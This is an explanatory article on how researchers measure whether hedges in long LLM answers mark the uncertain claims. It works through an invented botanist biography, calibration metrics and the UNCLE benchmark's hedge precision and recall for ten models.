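# Do hedges in long AI answers mark the claims that are uncertain?

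## What does it mean for a hedge to mark the uncertain claim?

A hedge is a word or phrase, such as "probably" or "I think", that lowers a speaker's commitment to a claim. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also hedge, but they state false claims in much the same fluent tone as true ones. One proposed remedy is to have them hedge wherever they are uncertain. When a reply makes a single claim, the only question is whether to hedge it. A biography or research report may make dozens of claims, some right and some wrong, so it also matters which ones are hedged.

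*Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) recounts two accounts of hedging from linguistics. George Lakoff argued in 1973 that belonging to a category is a matter of degree and that hedges make the boundary more or less fuzzy. Bruce Fraser later treated hedging as a way for speakers to show how committed they are to the truth of a statement. These ideas correspond to two kinds of hedge that *Navigating the Grey Area* (2023) distinguishes. Approximators, such as "about" or "kind of", make the content of a claim less precise, while plausibility shields, such as "I think", lower the speaker's commitment to a claim without changing its content. The difference matters for fact-checking because "born around 1911" may still be true if the real year is 1912, whereas "I think she was born in 1911" makes the same claim as "she was born in 1911" with less commitment.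 The definition above describes this second kind of hedge.

People's hedges carry information about how well they know something. *Training LLMs to Recognize Hedges in Spontaneous Narratives* (2024) cites experiments from the 1990s in which speakers' hedges matched how well they later did on a multiple-choice version of the same question, and listeners interpreted the hedges correctly. A reader who sees "I think" in a chatbot's answer can therefore reasonably expect it to mark a less certain claim, though it may or may not do so.

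### Ten claims, three of them wrong

Locating a hedge requires a unit smaller than the whole answer. The usual choice is the atomic claim, a statement that carries one piece of information and that a reader can check on its own. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) had annotators split model-written biographies into such units, which the paper calls atomic facts, and check each one against Wikipedia. They chose biographies because these consist mostly of specific statements that leave little room for debate. A ChatGPT biography of about 155 words contained roughly 35 facts. Even single sentences were too coarse a unit, since ChatGPT's held 4.4 facts on average and 40 percent of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts.

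A single confidence level for a whole answer is not enough when some of its claims are more certain than others. If a model attaches "70 percent confident" to a biography of ten claims, the figure could mean that about seven of them are right, or that there is a 70 percent chance that all ten are. Either way, the reader doesn't learn which claims to look up.

Take an invented botanist, Elin Marsk, and a short biography of her with no hedges in it:

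> Elin Marsk was a botanist, born in Gothenburg in 1911. She studied at Uppsala, wrote her thesis on mosses and joined an expedition to Greenland. Her field guide to Arctic mosses came out in 1952. She taught at Lund and died in 1989.

There are ten atomic claims here: her profession, birthplace, birth year, university, thesis subject, the expedition, the field guide's existence, its publication date, her teaching post, and her year of death. Suppose three are wrong because Marsk was actually born in 1914, the guide came out in 1956, and she taught at Oslo. The wording doesn't distinguish these three claims from the other seven.

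The model could have left the text as it was and added a closing caveat:

> Some of these details may be inaccurate, so please verify anything important.

It could have hedged three claims that happen to be true:

> Elin Marsk was a botanist born in 1911, probably in Gothenburg. She studied at Uppsala, wrote her thesis (I think on mosses) and joined an expedition to Greenland. Her field guide to Arctic mosses came out in 1952. She taught at Lund and may have died in 1989.

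Or it could have hedged the three that are false:

> Elin Marsk was a botanist. She was born in Gothenburg, probably in 1911. She studied at Uppsala, wrote her thesis on mosses and joined an expedition to Greenland. Her field guide to Arctic mosses came out, I think, in 1952. She may have taught at Lund, and she died in 1989.

The last two versions use the same three hedges, and a reader skimming for tone would find them equally modest. But a reader who has time to look up only three claims, and picks the hedged ones, will find every error in the final version and none in the version before it. That earlier version also leads the reader to trust 1911, 1952 and Lund more than those claims deserve. With no hedges, or with only the closing caveat, the reader has to pick three claims more or less at random and will find about one of the errors on average.

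Hedges like these are targeted hedges because each attaches to one identifiable claim. The closing sentence is a blanket caveat, a warning that covers a whole answer or topic without identifying the doubtful claims. The most familiar blanket caveats appear outside the answer. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) note in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* that all the major chatbot platforms display notices that the system can make mistakes, and that users often accept wrong answers anyway. Such a notice applies equally to every claim in a response, though in their example of a medical question, a model might be highly confident about the general facts and unsure of the specifics about listeria.

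A caveat can also be too broad without covering the whole answer. *LoGU* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) accepts "I don't know this person's birthday" as specific enough to be useful, but rejects the same admission about their "early life". For Marsk, "early life" would cover her birthplace, her birth year, Uppsala and the thesis, only one of which is wrong.

### Why a true caveat may not help

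Blanket caveats are usually true. "Some of these details may be inaccurate" is true of the Marsk biography and of nearly any long text. An author who has checked and believes every sentence of a book can still reasonably write in the preface that errors remain. That caveat is honest, but it doesn't help readers find the errors.

Putting an exact number on the caveat does not change this. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) describes a model that is right 60 percent of the time and gives every answer a confidence score of 0.6. The score is perfectly calibrated, meaning that it matches the model's accuracy, but it does not separate right answers from wrong ones. The same would happen if the model wrote "there is a 70 percent chance that" in front of all ten claims about Marsk. The figure would be correct on average, but the reader would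 know no more about which claims to check than they did from the closing caveat. A targeted hedge is informative only if other claims have a weaker hedge or none.

Blanket caveats may still be worth keeping, because a reader who had meant to check nothing might check something after seeing one. But they don't help the reader choose which claims to check.

A targeted hedge may or may not come with an answer. "Probably born in 1911" is a qualified claim, meaning a claim the model states with a hedge. "I am not sure when she was born" is a stated gap, an admission of not knowing that gives no answer. Both are common in research on the subject, and LoGU turns claims into gaps in its training data, replacing a full date of birth with an admission of not knowing when the person was born. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) argues that a drawback of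 withholding the answer is that the user has no plausible claims to weigh. Its example is a model that writes a clinical note while unsure of the diagnosis. If the note puts 60 percent on condition A and mentions B and C as possibilities, the doctor can use that information when choosing a treatment. Only a qualified claim can be fact-checked as right or wrong, because a stated gap contains no answer to compare with the record.

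### Three meanings of "doubtful"

In the Marsk example, "doubtful" meant false, which was easy to judge because the example came with the correct answers. Researchers have used "doubtful" to mean factually wrong, held with low confidence by the model, or weakly supported by the sources the answer cites.

Most readers care mainly about factual error. Even this has to be checked against a reference, so Min and colleagues label a fact as supported or not supported by Wikipedia rather than as true or false. In one disputed case they examined, Wikipedia contradicted itself about how many awards a director had won for a film.

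Intrinsic confidence is how sure the model is of a claim. Researchers usually estimate it by asking the model the same question many times, because a language model picks its words partly at random and its answers can vary. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, give the example of Barack Obama's year of birth. If the model keeps answering 1961, it is confident, and if some of its answers are 1962 and 1955, it is less so. They want the wording of each assertion in a response to match the model's confidence in that assertion. A model that is unsure of the year could then call Obama an American politician without qualification and say "I think" only when it gives the year.

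A model can be confident in a false claim or unsure of a true one. Suppose that a library catalogue misprinted the date of Marsk's field guide as 1952 and that websites copied the misprint. A model trained on those websites may answer 1952 every time, and so be confident but wrong. Suppose also that, when asked where Marsk studied, it answers Uppsala half the time and Stockholm or Lund otherwise. If the biography happens to contain Uppsala, the model is unsure but right. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, found both combinations in the models they tested. One of their examples also shows how much a model's confidence can depend on the wording of the question. Mistral-7B correctly placed the Java Trench in the Indian Ocean in all six of its answers to a plain prompt, but placed it in the Pacific when the prompt opened with a request for facts and precision.

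The choice between these two senses can reverse the verdict on an answer. The biography that hedged three true claims looked like the worst of the four. But if the model's repeated answers had disagreed about exactly those three claims and agreed on 1911, 1952 and Lund, then by the standard of intrinsic confidence it hedged correctly, because it hedged exactly where it was unsure. In their 2026 paper, Yona and colleagues call the remaining errors "honest mistakes", which they think only more knowledge will remove.

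Yona and colleagues argued in 2024 for judging hedges by the model's own uncertainty rather than by whether its claims are true. A model that cannot distinguish its true claims from its false ones could meet a truth-based standard only by hedging them all equally, which would make the hedges useless. Its own uncertainty, however, is in principle always available to it. One objection is that this standard is too lenient, because the reader is asking about Marsk and the model's confidence matters to them only as a clue to the facts. Both points seem right. How much they conflict depends on how well the model's confidence predicts whether its claims are true, which is an empirical question.

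The strength of the sources matters when a model searches for documents and writes a report with citations. *ICD 203*, a standard of the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence, requires intelligence analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources, including the age of the information and the possibility of deception. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, study the corresponding failure in AI-written reports, which they call smoothing. A report with this failure draws a conclusion from several documents, and some of the evidence supports at least part of it, but the conclusion as a whole is stronger or broader than the evidence warrants.

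In their main example, the AI-written report compares two ways of generating images, one that builds an image from discrete tokens, much as a language model builds text, and one centered on the diffusion model Stable Diffusion. The report concluded that the token approach "appears more promising", and two of the papers it cited supported this. But one of those two, on a model called Emu3, also included a table in which Emu3 scored below a Stable Diffusion model, and other results in the cited papers showed that the conclusion held only under certain conditions. A checker who asked only whether some citation supported the conclusion would have passed it. The word "appears" hedges the conclusion without identifying those conditions.

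Weak sourcing is different from error and from low confidence, as a version of the Marsk biography with citations would show. Each claim in the table below calls for a hedge in only one of these three senses of "doubtful."

| Claim | True? | Does the model repeat it consistently? | Do the cited sources support it? | Reason to hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The guide came out in 1952 | No | Yes | Yes, a library catalogue with a misprint | Factual error |
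| She studied at Uppsala | Yes | No, about half the time | Yes, the university's register | Low intrinsic confidence |
| She died in 1989 | Yes | Yes | Only in part: one obituary gives 1989, another 1990 | Weak sources |

In real answers, the same claim will often be doubtful in more than one sense. Obscure subjects tend to have little documentation, and Min and colleagues also found many more errors in biographies of obscure people.

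### From one fact to a paragraph

For years, most research on how models express uncertainty used very short answers, typically under ten words according to *UNCLE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). When an answer makes one claim, a hedge can be missing or unnecessary, but it cannot be attached to the wrong claim. Placement became a separate question in 2024, when several groups began studying paragraphs. Band and colleagues extended calibration from single claims to long texts. They call a text well calibrated if someone who has read it can assign accurate probabilities to the answers to related questions. Yona and colleagues' definition covers responses with any number of assertions, although they tested it on one-fact questions. LoGU distinguished two failures, calling a model's reluctance to hedge "uncertainty suppression" and hedges that do not match what the model knows "uncertainty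 misalignment".

These groups disagreed on what a hedge should match. Band and colleagues compare hedges with the correct answer, and Yona and colleagues compare them with the model's own confidence. Yang and colleagues take a position between the two in LoGU. They count an expression of uncertainty as accurate if the model gets the corresponding short question wrong, treating the wrong answer as evidence of missing knowledge. Singha Roy and colleagues (2026) compare hedges with the cited documents. A model can therefore do well in one of these studies and badly in another without the results contradicting each other.

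## How is the placement of hedges measured?

Researchers usually measure placement by splitting an answer into atomic claims, finding the hedges, deciding which claim each hedge covers, labeling each claim as doubtful or not, and comparing the hedges with the labels. Language models do much of this work. A mistake at any step can make a well-placed hedge look misplaced or a misplaced one look well placed.

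### Splitting an answer without losing its hedges

In most splitters, as in FActScore's, a language model reads a passage and lists the separate facts in it. This suits fact-checking but can spoil a study of hedging. Suppose a splitter turns "She may have taught at Lund", from the Marsk biography, into "She taught at Lund". A fact-checker can now easily mark the claim as false, but the study records an unhedged false claim where the model had hedged. If the splitter keeps the hedge, a checker that reads the claim literally may mark it as true because she could have taught there.

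Splitters differ in how they handle hedges. *CREDENCE* (2026) sets four requirements for a good split: at most one checkable assertion per claim, full coverage of the sentence's meaning, no lost names, and no near-duplicates. None of them mentions hedges, so keeping "may" depends on whether the model treats it as part of the meaning. The prompt in *VeriFact* (2025), a system for checking clinical text against patients' health records, allows a claim to be a hypothesis and calls for the full context of each claim. *TriQua* (2026) attaches labelled qualifiers, such as time, place, conditions and source, to a base fact. It treats an attribution as the main fact, so "a biographer estimates that she was born in 1911" becomes a claim about what the biographer estimates, which could be true even though Marsk was born in 1914.

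*A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) compared several splitting methods on two sentences by GPT-4 and concluded that the examples in a prompt seemed to influence the split more than the instruction did. Two sentences are weak evidence, but if the finding holds, an instruction to keep hedges may have little effect when none of the examples contains one. None of the methods split the date given for Alfred Hitchcock into day, month and year. If a model wrote "born in May 1911, perhaps on the 3rd", such a splitter would keep the date as one claim and could treat the month and year as hedged too.

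One way to avoid these problems is to choose the claims in advance. In UNCLE, Yang and colleagues name the facts that each paragraph must cover. For the film *V for Vendetta*, these are its running time, original language, production designer, producer, distribution format and awards. A judge model then looks for each fact in the paragraph and compares it with an answer from the database Wikidata. Every model is tested on the same facts, but hedges on other claims in the paragraph aren't measured. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) uses only tasks where the entire output has a single correct form. This removes disputes about splitting and labelling claims, but the method can't be used for biographies, which have no single correct text.

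### Finding the hedges and their scope

The simplest hedge detector is a list of words. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) includes a program that returns 1 if a response contains no hedging markers and 0 otherwise. This program can show whether an answer about the Bronze Age collapse contains hedges, but not which claims they apply to. Word lists can also misclassify words that have several uses. "May" is a hedge in "she may have taught at Lund" but not in "visitors may enter the garden".

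A language model can take context into account when identifying hedges. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, used one to extract hedges and checked its output against 300 samples they had annotated by hand. The model found every hedge, and 97 percent of what it extracted was correct. However, their text was easier than most, because they had told the models that wrote it to answer briefly, with at most one hedge per sentence, and they discarded sentences with more.

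An evaluator who finds a hedge may still not know which claims it covers. In "She probably studied at Uppsala and wrote her thesis on mosses", one reader might apply "probably" to both claims and another only to the first. A paragraph that opens with "I am unsure of the dates" hedges every date in it, even those several sentences later. Liu and Cohan score each sentence as a unit, which avoids having to decide which claims within a sentence a hedge covers, but a hedge on one claim then lowers the score of every other claim in that sentence.

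UNCLE's judge labels each listed fact by whether the paragraph expresses uncertainty about it. A hedged claim and an admission of not knowing get the same label, and the label does not show whether a hedged claim was correct. Two annotators checked 100 samples and estimated the judge's error rate for long answers at 5 percent. Most of the errors involved long numbers, or partly correct answers that also contained false information.

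### Is the claim true, and does the model know it?

A stated gap has no answer to check, so LoGU and UNCLE test whether the model could have supplied the fact.

To check a hedge in LoGU, Yang and colleagues ask the model one short question, such as "When was this company founded?", and count the hedge as justified if the answer is wrong. They use GPT-4o to identify hedges about vague topics and leave those out. In UNCLE, they ask the short question five times, with enough randomness for the answers to vary, and count a fact as unknown only if all five answers are wrong.

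The two tests can disagree sharply about half-remembered facts. The table assumes that each try is independent and has the same chance of success.

| Chance of a right answer on each try | Chance that one try labels the fact unknown | Chance that five tries label it unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 59% |
| 20% | 80% | 33% |
| 50% | 50% | 3% |
| 90% | 10% | Almost 0% |

In the earlier example, the model named Uppsala as Marsk's university about half the time. That seems a good reason to hedge, but UNCLE's test would almost always label the fact as known and count the hedge as a mistake. LoGU's test can make the opposite error and label a well-known fact as unknown because of one unlucky answer. Yang and colleagues acknowledge in UNCLE that a stricter threshold could identify a middle category, "Maybe Known".

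Both tests depend on the accuracy of the model's answers as well as its confidence. Both would label the date of Marsk's field guide as unknown for the model that always repeats the misprint, so a hedge on the date would count as correct even though the model's confidence is high.

### Precision, recall and the base rate

With the hedges and labels in place, the rest is counting. Suppose a model writes ten biographies with ten claims each, and the evaluator sorts the 100 claims as Yang and colleagues do in UNCLE:

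| | Unhedged and correct | Unhedged and wrong | Hedged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 56 | 4 | 10 | 70 |
| Unknown | 3 | 15 | 12 | 30 |
| Total | 59 | 19 | 22 | 100 |

The five measures in UNCLE all come from this table. "Hedged" includes stated gaps here.

| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge precision, or Uncertain Accuracy (UA) | hedged unknown claims ÷ all hedged claims | 12/22 = 55% |
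| Hedge recall, or Unknown to Uncertain Rate (UUR) | hedged unknown claims ÷ all unknown claims | 12/30 = 40% |
| Factual Accuracy (FA) | correct unhedged claims ÷ all unhedged claims | 59/78 = 76% |
| Known to Correct Rate (KCR) | known claims stated correctly without a hedge ÷ all known claims | 56/70 = 80% |
| Expression Accuracy (EA) | (known claims stated correctly without a hedge + hedged unknown claims) ÷ all claims | 68/100 = 68% |

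Precision and recall measure placement most directly. Factual Accuracy covers only what the model states plainly, so a model could reach 100 percent by hedging everything except one fact it was sure of. The Known to Correct Rate would reveal this, since it falls whenever the model hedges something it knows. Expression Accuracy combines the two kinds of success, but it can change very little with hedging when most facts are known. If this model dropped all its hedges and got the ten known facts right, its Expression Accuracy would fall only from 68 to 66 percent, even though it would no longer mark anything as uncertain.

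Only 30 of the 100 claims are unknown, so hedges placed at random would have a precision of about 30 percent. This is the base rate, and the model's precision of 55 percent is almost twice as high. Another model with 60 unknown claims out of 100 could reach a precision of 60 percent by hedging at random. It would appear to place its hedges better than the first model only because more of its claims were unknown.

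Recall also has to be compared with chance. A model that hedges 22 percent of its claims at random will hedge about 22 percent of the unknown ones, and a model that hedges everything will have 100 percent recall. The model in the table hedged 22 percent of its claims and had 40 percent recall, about 1.8 times what chance would give. Its precision is better than chance by the same factor.

UNCLE's results table omits the base rate, but a reader can recover it. Expression Accuracy is an average of KCR and UUR, weighted by the shares of known and unknown facts, which gives:

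base rate = (KCR − EA) ÷ (KCR − UUR)

For the table above, that is (80 − 68) ÷ (80 − 40), or 30 percent. The choice of knowledge test also affects the base rate. With five tries, UNCLE will label fewer facts as unknown than LoGU would with one try for the same model, so the two papers' precision figures are not directly comparable.

*Wrong with Confidence* (2026) gives a real example, though it uses single answers rather than long texts. When models hedged without being asked to, 64.0 percent of their hedged answers were wrong, compared with 40.2 percent of their unhedged answers. The study's other figures imply that about 44 percent of all answers were wrong, so the hedges carried some information, but much less than a reader might infer from the 64.0 percent alone. Three-quarters of the wrong answers had no hedge.

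### Turning words into numbers

Researchers convert a claim's wording into decisiveness, a number from 0 to 1, because counting hedges doesn't distinguish "almost certainly" from "I doubt it". Yona and colleagues defined decisiveness in 2024 as the probability a reader would give to a claim based only on the response's wording, ignoring anything else they know about the subject.

One source of such numbers is a survey by Fagen-Ulmschneider, which asked people what probability they attach to common phrases. Liu and Cohan list the median answers for 16 of them, including 0.95 for "almost certain", 0.70 for "likely" and "probably", 0.50 for "about even" and 0.20 for "unlikely". People agree more closely on some phrases than on others. The middle half of the answers were all 0.50 for "about even" but ranged from 0.65 to 0.85 for "we believe". A fixed list also ignores context, and *Internal,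 Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* warns that the meaning of "I think" and "probably" depends heavily on it.

Another option is to have a language model rate each sentence. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, compared such a judge's ratings with human ratings. The correlation was 0.88 for short answers containing phrases from the survey but only 0.63 for longer texts. The short test was also easier because some of the same phrases appear in the judge's instructions. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) uses several judge models together so that their individual biases partly cancel out, though this won't remove a bias they share.

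Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) objected in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* that a list of 18 phrases is too narrow. They collected 10,000 uncertain statements from four language models and had five people rate each from 0 to 100. They then trained a small model, called a mapper, to predict the ratings. Its typical error was about 7 points, compared with 14 to 20 for the language-model judges they tested.

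The comparison probably overstates how well the mapper performs. Tao and colleagues discarded ratings far from the average for each confidence level and kept a statement for testing only if at least three of its five ratings remained. That left 1,622 statements, most of them moderately confident, and removed many on which people disagreed. The mapper was also trained on ratings that had passed the same filter. It may still be the better tool, but ordinary hedges are probably harder to score than those in the test.

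Studies don't agree on how to score a model's statement that it doesn't know something. Tao and colleagues told their raters to score a refusal to answer as 0. Gani and colleagues used a judge prompt that gives refusals the maximum score, and one of its examples rates "not enough information" at 1.0. Yona and colleagues (2024) exclude refusals from their scores. If a model writes in a biography that it doesn't know Marsk's birth year, the answer could therefore count as extremely hesitant, fully decisive or neither, depending on the study.

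### How expected calibration error can reward blanket hedging

Once each claim has a number, researchers can check whether the numbers match the facts. A common measure is expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator groups claims by stated confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and the share of correct claims in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

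ECE = Σ (claims in group ÷ all claims) × |share correct − average confidence|

Giving all ten claims in the Marsk example 70 percent confidence achieves the best possible ECE, which is 0. The claims all fall into one group, whose average confidence and share correct are both 0.7. Writing "probably" before every claim would have the same result, since the median reader takes the word to mean 70 percent.

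If the model instead puts 90 percent on each true claim and 20 percent on each false one, a reader can see which three to doubt, but the ECE is worse than it was for the version that gave the reader no such help. The true claims are off by 0.1 and the false ones by 0.2, so the ECE is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.13.

The two versions differ in AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim has higher confidence than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. The blanket 70 percent produces only ties and scores 0.5, while the second version scores a perfect 1. But AUROC depends only on how the claims rank by confidence, so it would still be 1 if the model put 99 percent on the true claims and 98 percent on the false ones.

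The Brier score is sensitive to both order and size. It is the average squared distance between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for true, 0 for false), so lower is better. For the blanket 70 percent, the seven true claims each contribute 0.3² and the three false ones each contribute 0.7², for an average of 0.21. The second version scores 0.019. The table adds other ways of hedging the same ten claims, counting "probably" as 70 percent and an unhedged claim as 100 percent.

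| How the model hedges | ECE (lower is better) | AUROC (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| "Probably" on all ten claims | 0 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| "Probably" on three true claims | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| "Probably" on the three false claims | 0.21 | 1 | 0.15 |
| 90% on true claims, 20% on false ones | 0.13 | 1 | 0.019 |

The fourth row is the version of the biography that hedged the three errors and nothing else. Its hedges were in the right places, but its ECE is poor because "probably" expressed too much confidence in claims that were all false.

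The Brier score is one of the proper scoring rules, which give a forecaster the best expected score for reporting the true probabilities. Band and colleagues use another, the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. In line with their definition of calibration, they score a reader's forecasts instead of the model's sentences. They don't have to split the text or locate each hedge, because a hedge affects the score only by changing the reader's forecast. The score therefore also depends on the reader, and a well-hedged answer could score badly because its reader was careless.

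### Comparing wording with the model's own confidence

Researchers who judge hedges by intrinsic confidence replace the true-or-false label with an estimate of that confidence. Liu and Cohan generate 20 more answers to the same question and have a judge model compare each sentence of the original answer with them. Each new answer scores 0 if it agrees with the sentence, 1 if it contradicts it, and 0.5 if it does neither. Confidence is 1 minus the average score. The judge matched human labels 98 percent of the time on short answers, but long answers pose a further problem because they vary in what they mention. If none of the other 20 biographies mentions Marsk's thesis, the sentence about it gets a confidence of 0.5, the same as a claim that half of them support and half contradict.

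The faithfulness of a response is then:

faithfulness = 1 − the mean over sentences of |decisiveness − intrinsic confidence|

Suppose a model is fully confident that Marsk was a botanist (1.0), unsure that she studied at Uppsala (0.5), and fairly confident that she died in 1989 (0.9). If it states all three claims plainly, the gaps are 0, 0.5 and 0.1, and faithfulness is 0.8. Hedging only the Uppsala claim with "probably" (0.7) reduces that gap to 0.2 and raises the score to 0.9. Hedging all three with "probably" lowers the score to 0.77.

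The model that never hedged still scored 0.8 because it was confident about most of what it wrote. To correct for this, Yona and colleagues introduced conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG) in 2024. As *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) explains, the evaluator sorts responses into ten bins by average confidence, from 0–0.1 up to 0.9–1, finds the mean faithfulness in each bin, and averages those means, giving each bin equal weight. A model that is usually confident therefore can't score high just by always sounding confident.

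Yona and colleagues give 0.5 as the baseline for a model whose wording ignores its confidence. This is correct for a model that never hedges, but a calculation for one-claim answers with confidence spread evenly from 0 to 1 shows that it is wrong for some other models whose wording ignores their confidence.

| How the model chooses its wording | cMFG |
|---|---|
| Decisiveness always equals confidence | 1 |
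| Never hedges (1.0) | 0.50 |
| Does the reverse, sounding surest when least confident | 0.50 |
| Decisiveness spread evenly at random from 0 to 1 | 0.67 |
| "Probably" on every answer (0.7) | 0.71 |
| "About even" on every answer (0.5) | 0.75 |

Blanket hedging scores well on cMFG because its middling decisiveness is never very far from the model's confidence. A blanket "probably" scores slightly higher than the best model-and-prompt combination in Yona and colleagues' 2024 tests, which reached 0.70. Since a cMFG above 0.5 is not enough to show that hedges follow confidence, researchers also need to check whether decisiveness rises and falls with confidence. Yona and colleagues plotted decisiveness against confidence for some of their best results. On such a plot, a blanket hedge would appear as a flat line.

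Long texts mix claims the model is sure of with claims it is not, so their average confidence may fall within a narrow range and leave many of the ten bins empty. Gani and colleagues point out that a perfectly faithful model whose confidence runs only from 0.6 to 1 can score well below 1 if the evaluator fills the empty bins with a default value. Their version, cMFG*, puts equal numbers of responses in each bin, gives more weight to bins that span a wider range of confidence, and ignores ranges the model never uses. The score for never hedging then depends on the model's confidence range. If confidence runs evenly from 0.6 to 1, never hedging would score 0.8 on cMFG*, so a score of 0.75 would be worse than not hedging.

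## Do models hedge the claims they get wrong?

Mostly they don't. In UNCLE, ten models hedged at most 6 percent of the facts they did not know, although they were prompted to say when they were unsure. For most of the models, hedges fell on unknown facts only slightly more often than they would have by chance. Newer models seem to do somewhat better on questions with a single answer, but the evidence on long answers comes from 2023 and 2024 models.

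### Ten models told to say when they are unsure

Yang and colleagues specified the facts that each UNCLE paragraph must cover because open-ended requests make models hard to compare. If asked only to introduce *The Godfather*, one model may write about the plot and another about the cast, and either may hedge details that hardly matter.

The benchmark covers 1,066 people, companies, films, astronomical objects and diseases from Wikidata. Some have many recorded properties and others have few, which is a rough measure of how much information about them is available online. The benchmark has 3,932 prompts for paragraphs that must include certain facts, and more than 20,000 short questions, each about one of those facts. For example, one prompt asks for a paragraph about Pluto that includes its mass, radius, orbital period and density, and the paired short questions ask for each of these separately.

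The paragraph prompt ends with "You should express uncertainty for any aspect you are unsure about." The ten models included GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-Chat, along with smaller and larger versions of Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.

A hedge would be especially useful on facts that a model got wrong in all five tries, but the models rarely hedged them. Hedge recall, the share of these facts that a model hedged, was highest for GPT-4, at 6.0 percent. Eight of the ten models were below 3 percent, including Llama-3-70B at about 0.8 percent.

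The models probably left out some of the facts they were counted as failing to hedge, rather than misstating them. UNCLE tells its judge model to put a fact that the paragraph never mentions in the same category as a false statement. A model that didn't know a film's producer and left the producer out would therefore be scored as if it had named the wrong one. Omissions can't explain most of the result, because the prompts name every fact the paragraph should contain. Even if half of GPT-4's unhedged unknown facts were omissions, it would have hedged only about one in nine of the unknown facts it did include.

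The model may have left out other hedges because it was confident but wrong, as with the misprinted date of Marsk's field guide. UNCLE's results don't show how often this happened.

### Are the hedges better placed than chance?

Hedge precision in the long answers ran from 8.25 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 57.8 percent for Qwen2-7B. It was between 37.2 and 57.8 percent for the six open-source models (Llama, Mistral and Qwen2) and between 8.25 and 32.3 percent for the four that the paper classes as closed. These figures support what Yang and colleagues write in their introduction, that open-source models hedge more accurately, but in one passage of their results they say that closed models do.

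The table below compares each model's precision with its base rate, using the formula given earlier. The base rates, the shares of known facts hedged and the ratios are calculated from UNCLE's published results. Yang and colleagues do not report them.

| Model | Unknown facts hedged (recall) | Known facts hedged | Hedge precision | Base rate | Precision ÷ base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.0% | 3.7% | 8.25% | 25% | 0.3 |
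| GPT-4 | 6.0% | 6.8% | 13.8% | 15% | 0.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.1% | 1.0% | 41.2% | 38% | 1.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.2% | 1.8% | 46.7% | 42% | 1.1 |
| Qwen2-7B | 4.0% | 3.0% | 57.8% | 51% | 1.1 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.8% | 0.7% | 29.2% | 26% | 1.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.1% | 1.4% | 32.3% | 25% | 1.3 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 1.9% | 1.2% | 37.2% | 27% | 1.4 |
| Qwen2-72B | 2.8% | 1.6% | 44.3% | 32% | 1.4 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.8% | 0.4% | 40.0% | 23% | 1.7 |

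Llama-3-8B hedged 1.1 percent of the facts it didn't know and 1.0 percent of those it knew, as calculated from the columns. Out of 10,000 facts, about 3,840 would be unknown to it, and it would hedge about 43 of those. Since 41.2 percent of its hedges are on unknown facts, it would use about 104 hedges in all, leaving 61 for the 6,160 facts it knows.

A hedge from GPT-4, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B or Qwen2-7B is a very weak sign of whether the model knows the fact. These models rarely hedge, and they hedge known and unknown facts at almost the same rate. Qwen2-7B has the highest precision of the ten models mainly because it doesn't know half of the facts. Llama-3-70B has lower precision, but it hedges unknown facts about twice as often as known ones. In all three families with two sizes, the larger model did better relative to chance than the smaller one. Size doesn't fully explain the differences,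 though, since GPT-4 did no better than chance.

Some of these differences rest on few hedges. If Yang and colleagues scored every model on about 20,000 facts, Llama-3-70B used about 90 hedges, 36 of them on unknown facts. Random placement would have put about 21 on unknown facts, so the model probably does hedge them more often than chance. Llama-3-8B used about 200 hedges, and its gap of three percentage points between precision and base rate could easily be due to chance.

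The figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-Chat are less certain. UNCLE uses the same test of knowledge for long and short answers, so both sets of results should give the same base rate. The two rates agree to within 1.5 points for eight models, but Claude's is 25 percent from the long answers and 13 percent from the short ones, and DeepSeek's is 26 percent from the long answers and 20 percent from the short ones. Claude's precision is below both of its base rates, but how far below is unclear. DeepSeek's hedges could be 1.1 or 1.4 times as precise as random ones, depending on which base rate is used.

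#### Half-remembered facts

UNCLE's lenient test of knowledge can make sensible hedges look misplaced, so precision below the base rate does not necessarily mean that a model hedges the wrong facts.

Suppose a model's answer covers 100 facts. The model always gets 50 of them right, gets 30 right half the time, and always gets 20 wrong. It states the 20 it always gets wrong without hedging, perhaps because it repeats the same wrong answers, and puts "probably" on ten of the 30 it sometimes gets right. About five of the ten hedged claims will be wrong, compared with about 35 of the 100 claims overall. A reader who checked the hedged claims first would find errors faster than one who checked at random.

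UNCLE would nevertheless score these hedges as much worse than random. It would label nearly all the half-remembered facts as known, so the model's precision would be around 3 percent, compared with a base rate of about 21 percent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's hedges and many of GPT-4's might have been of this kind. The published figures don't show whether this is so, because they don't separate facts that a model got right once from facts it got right every time.

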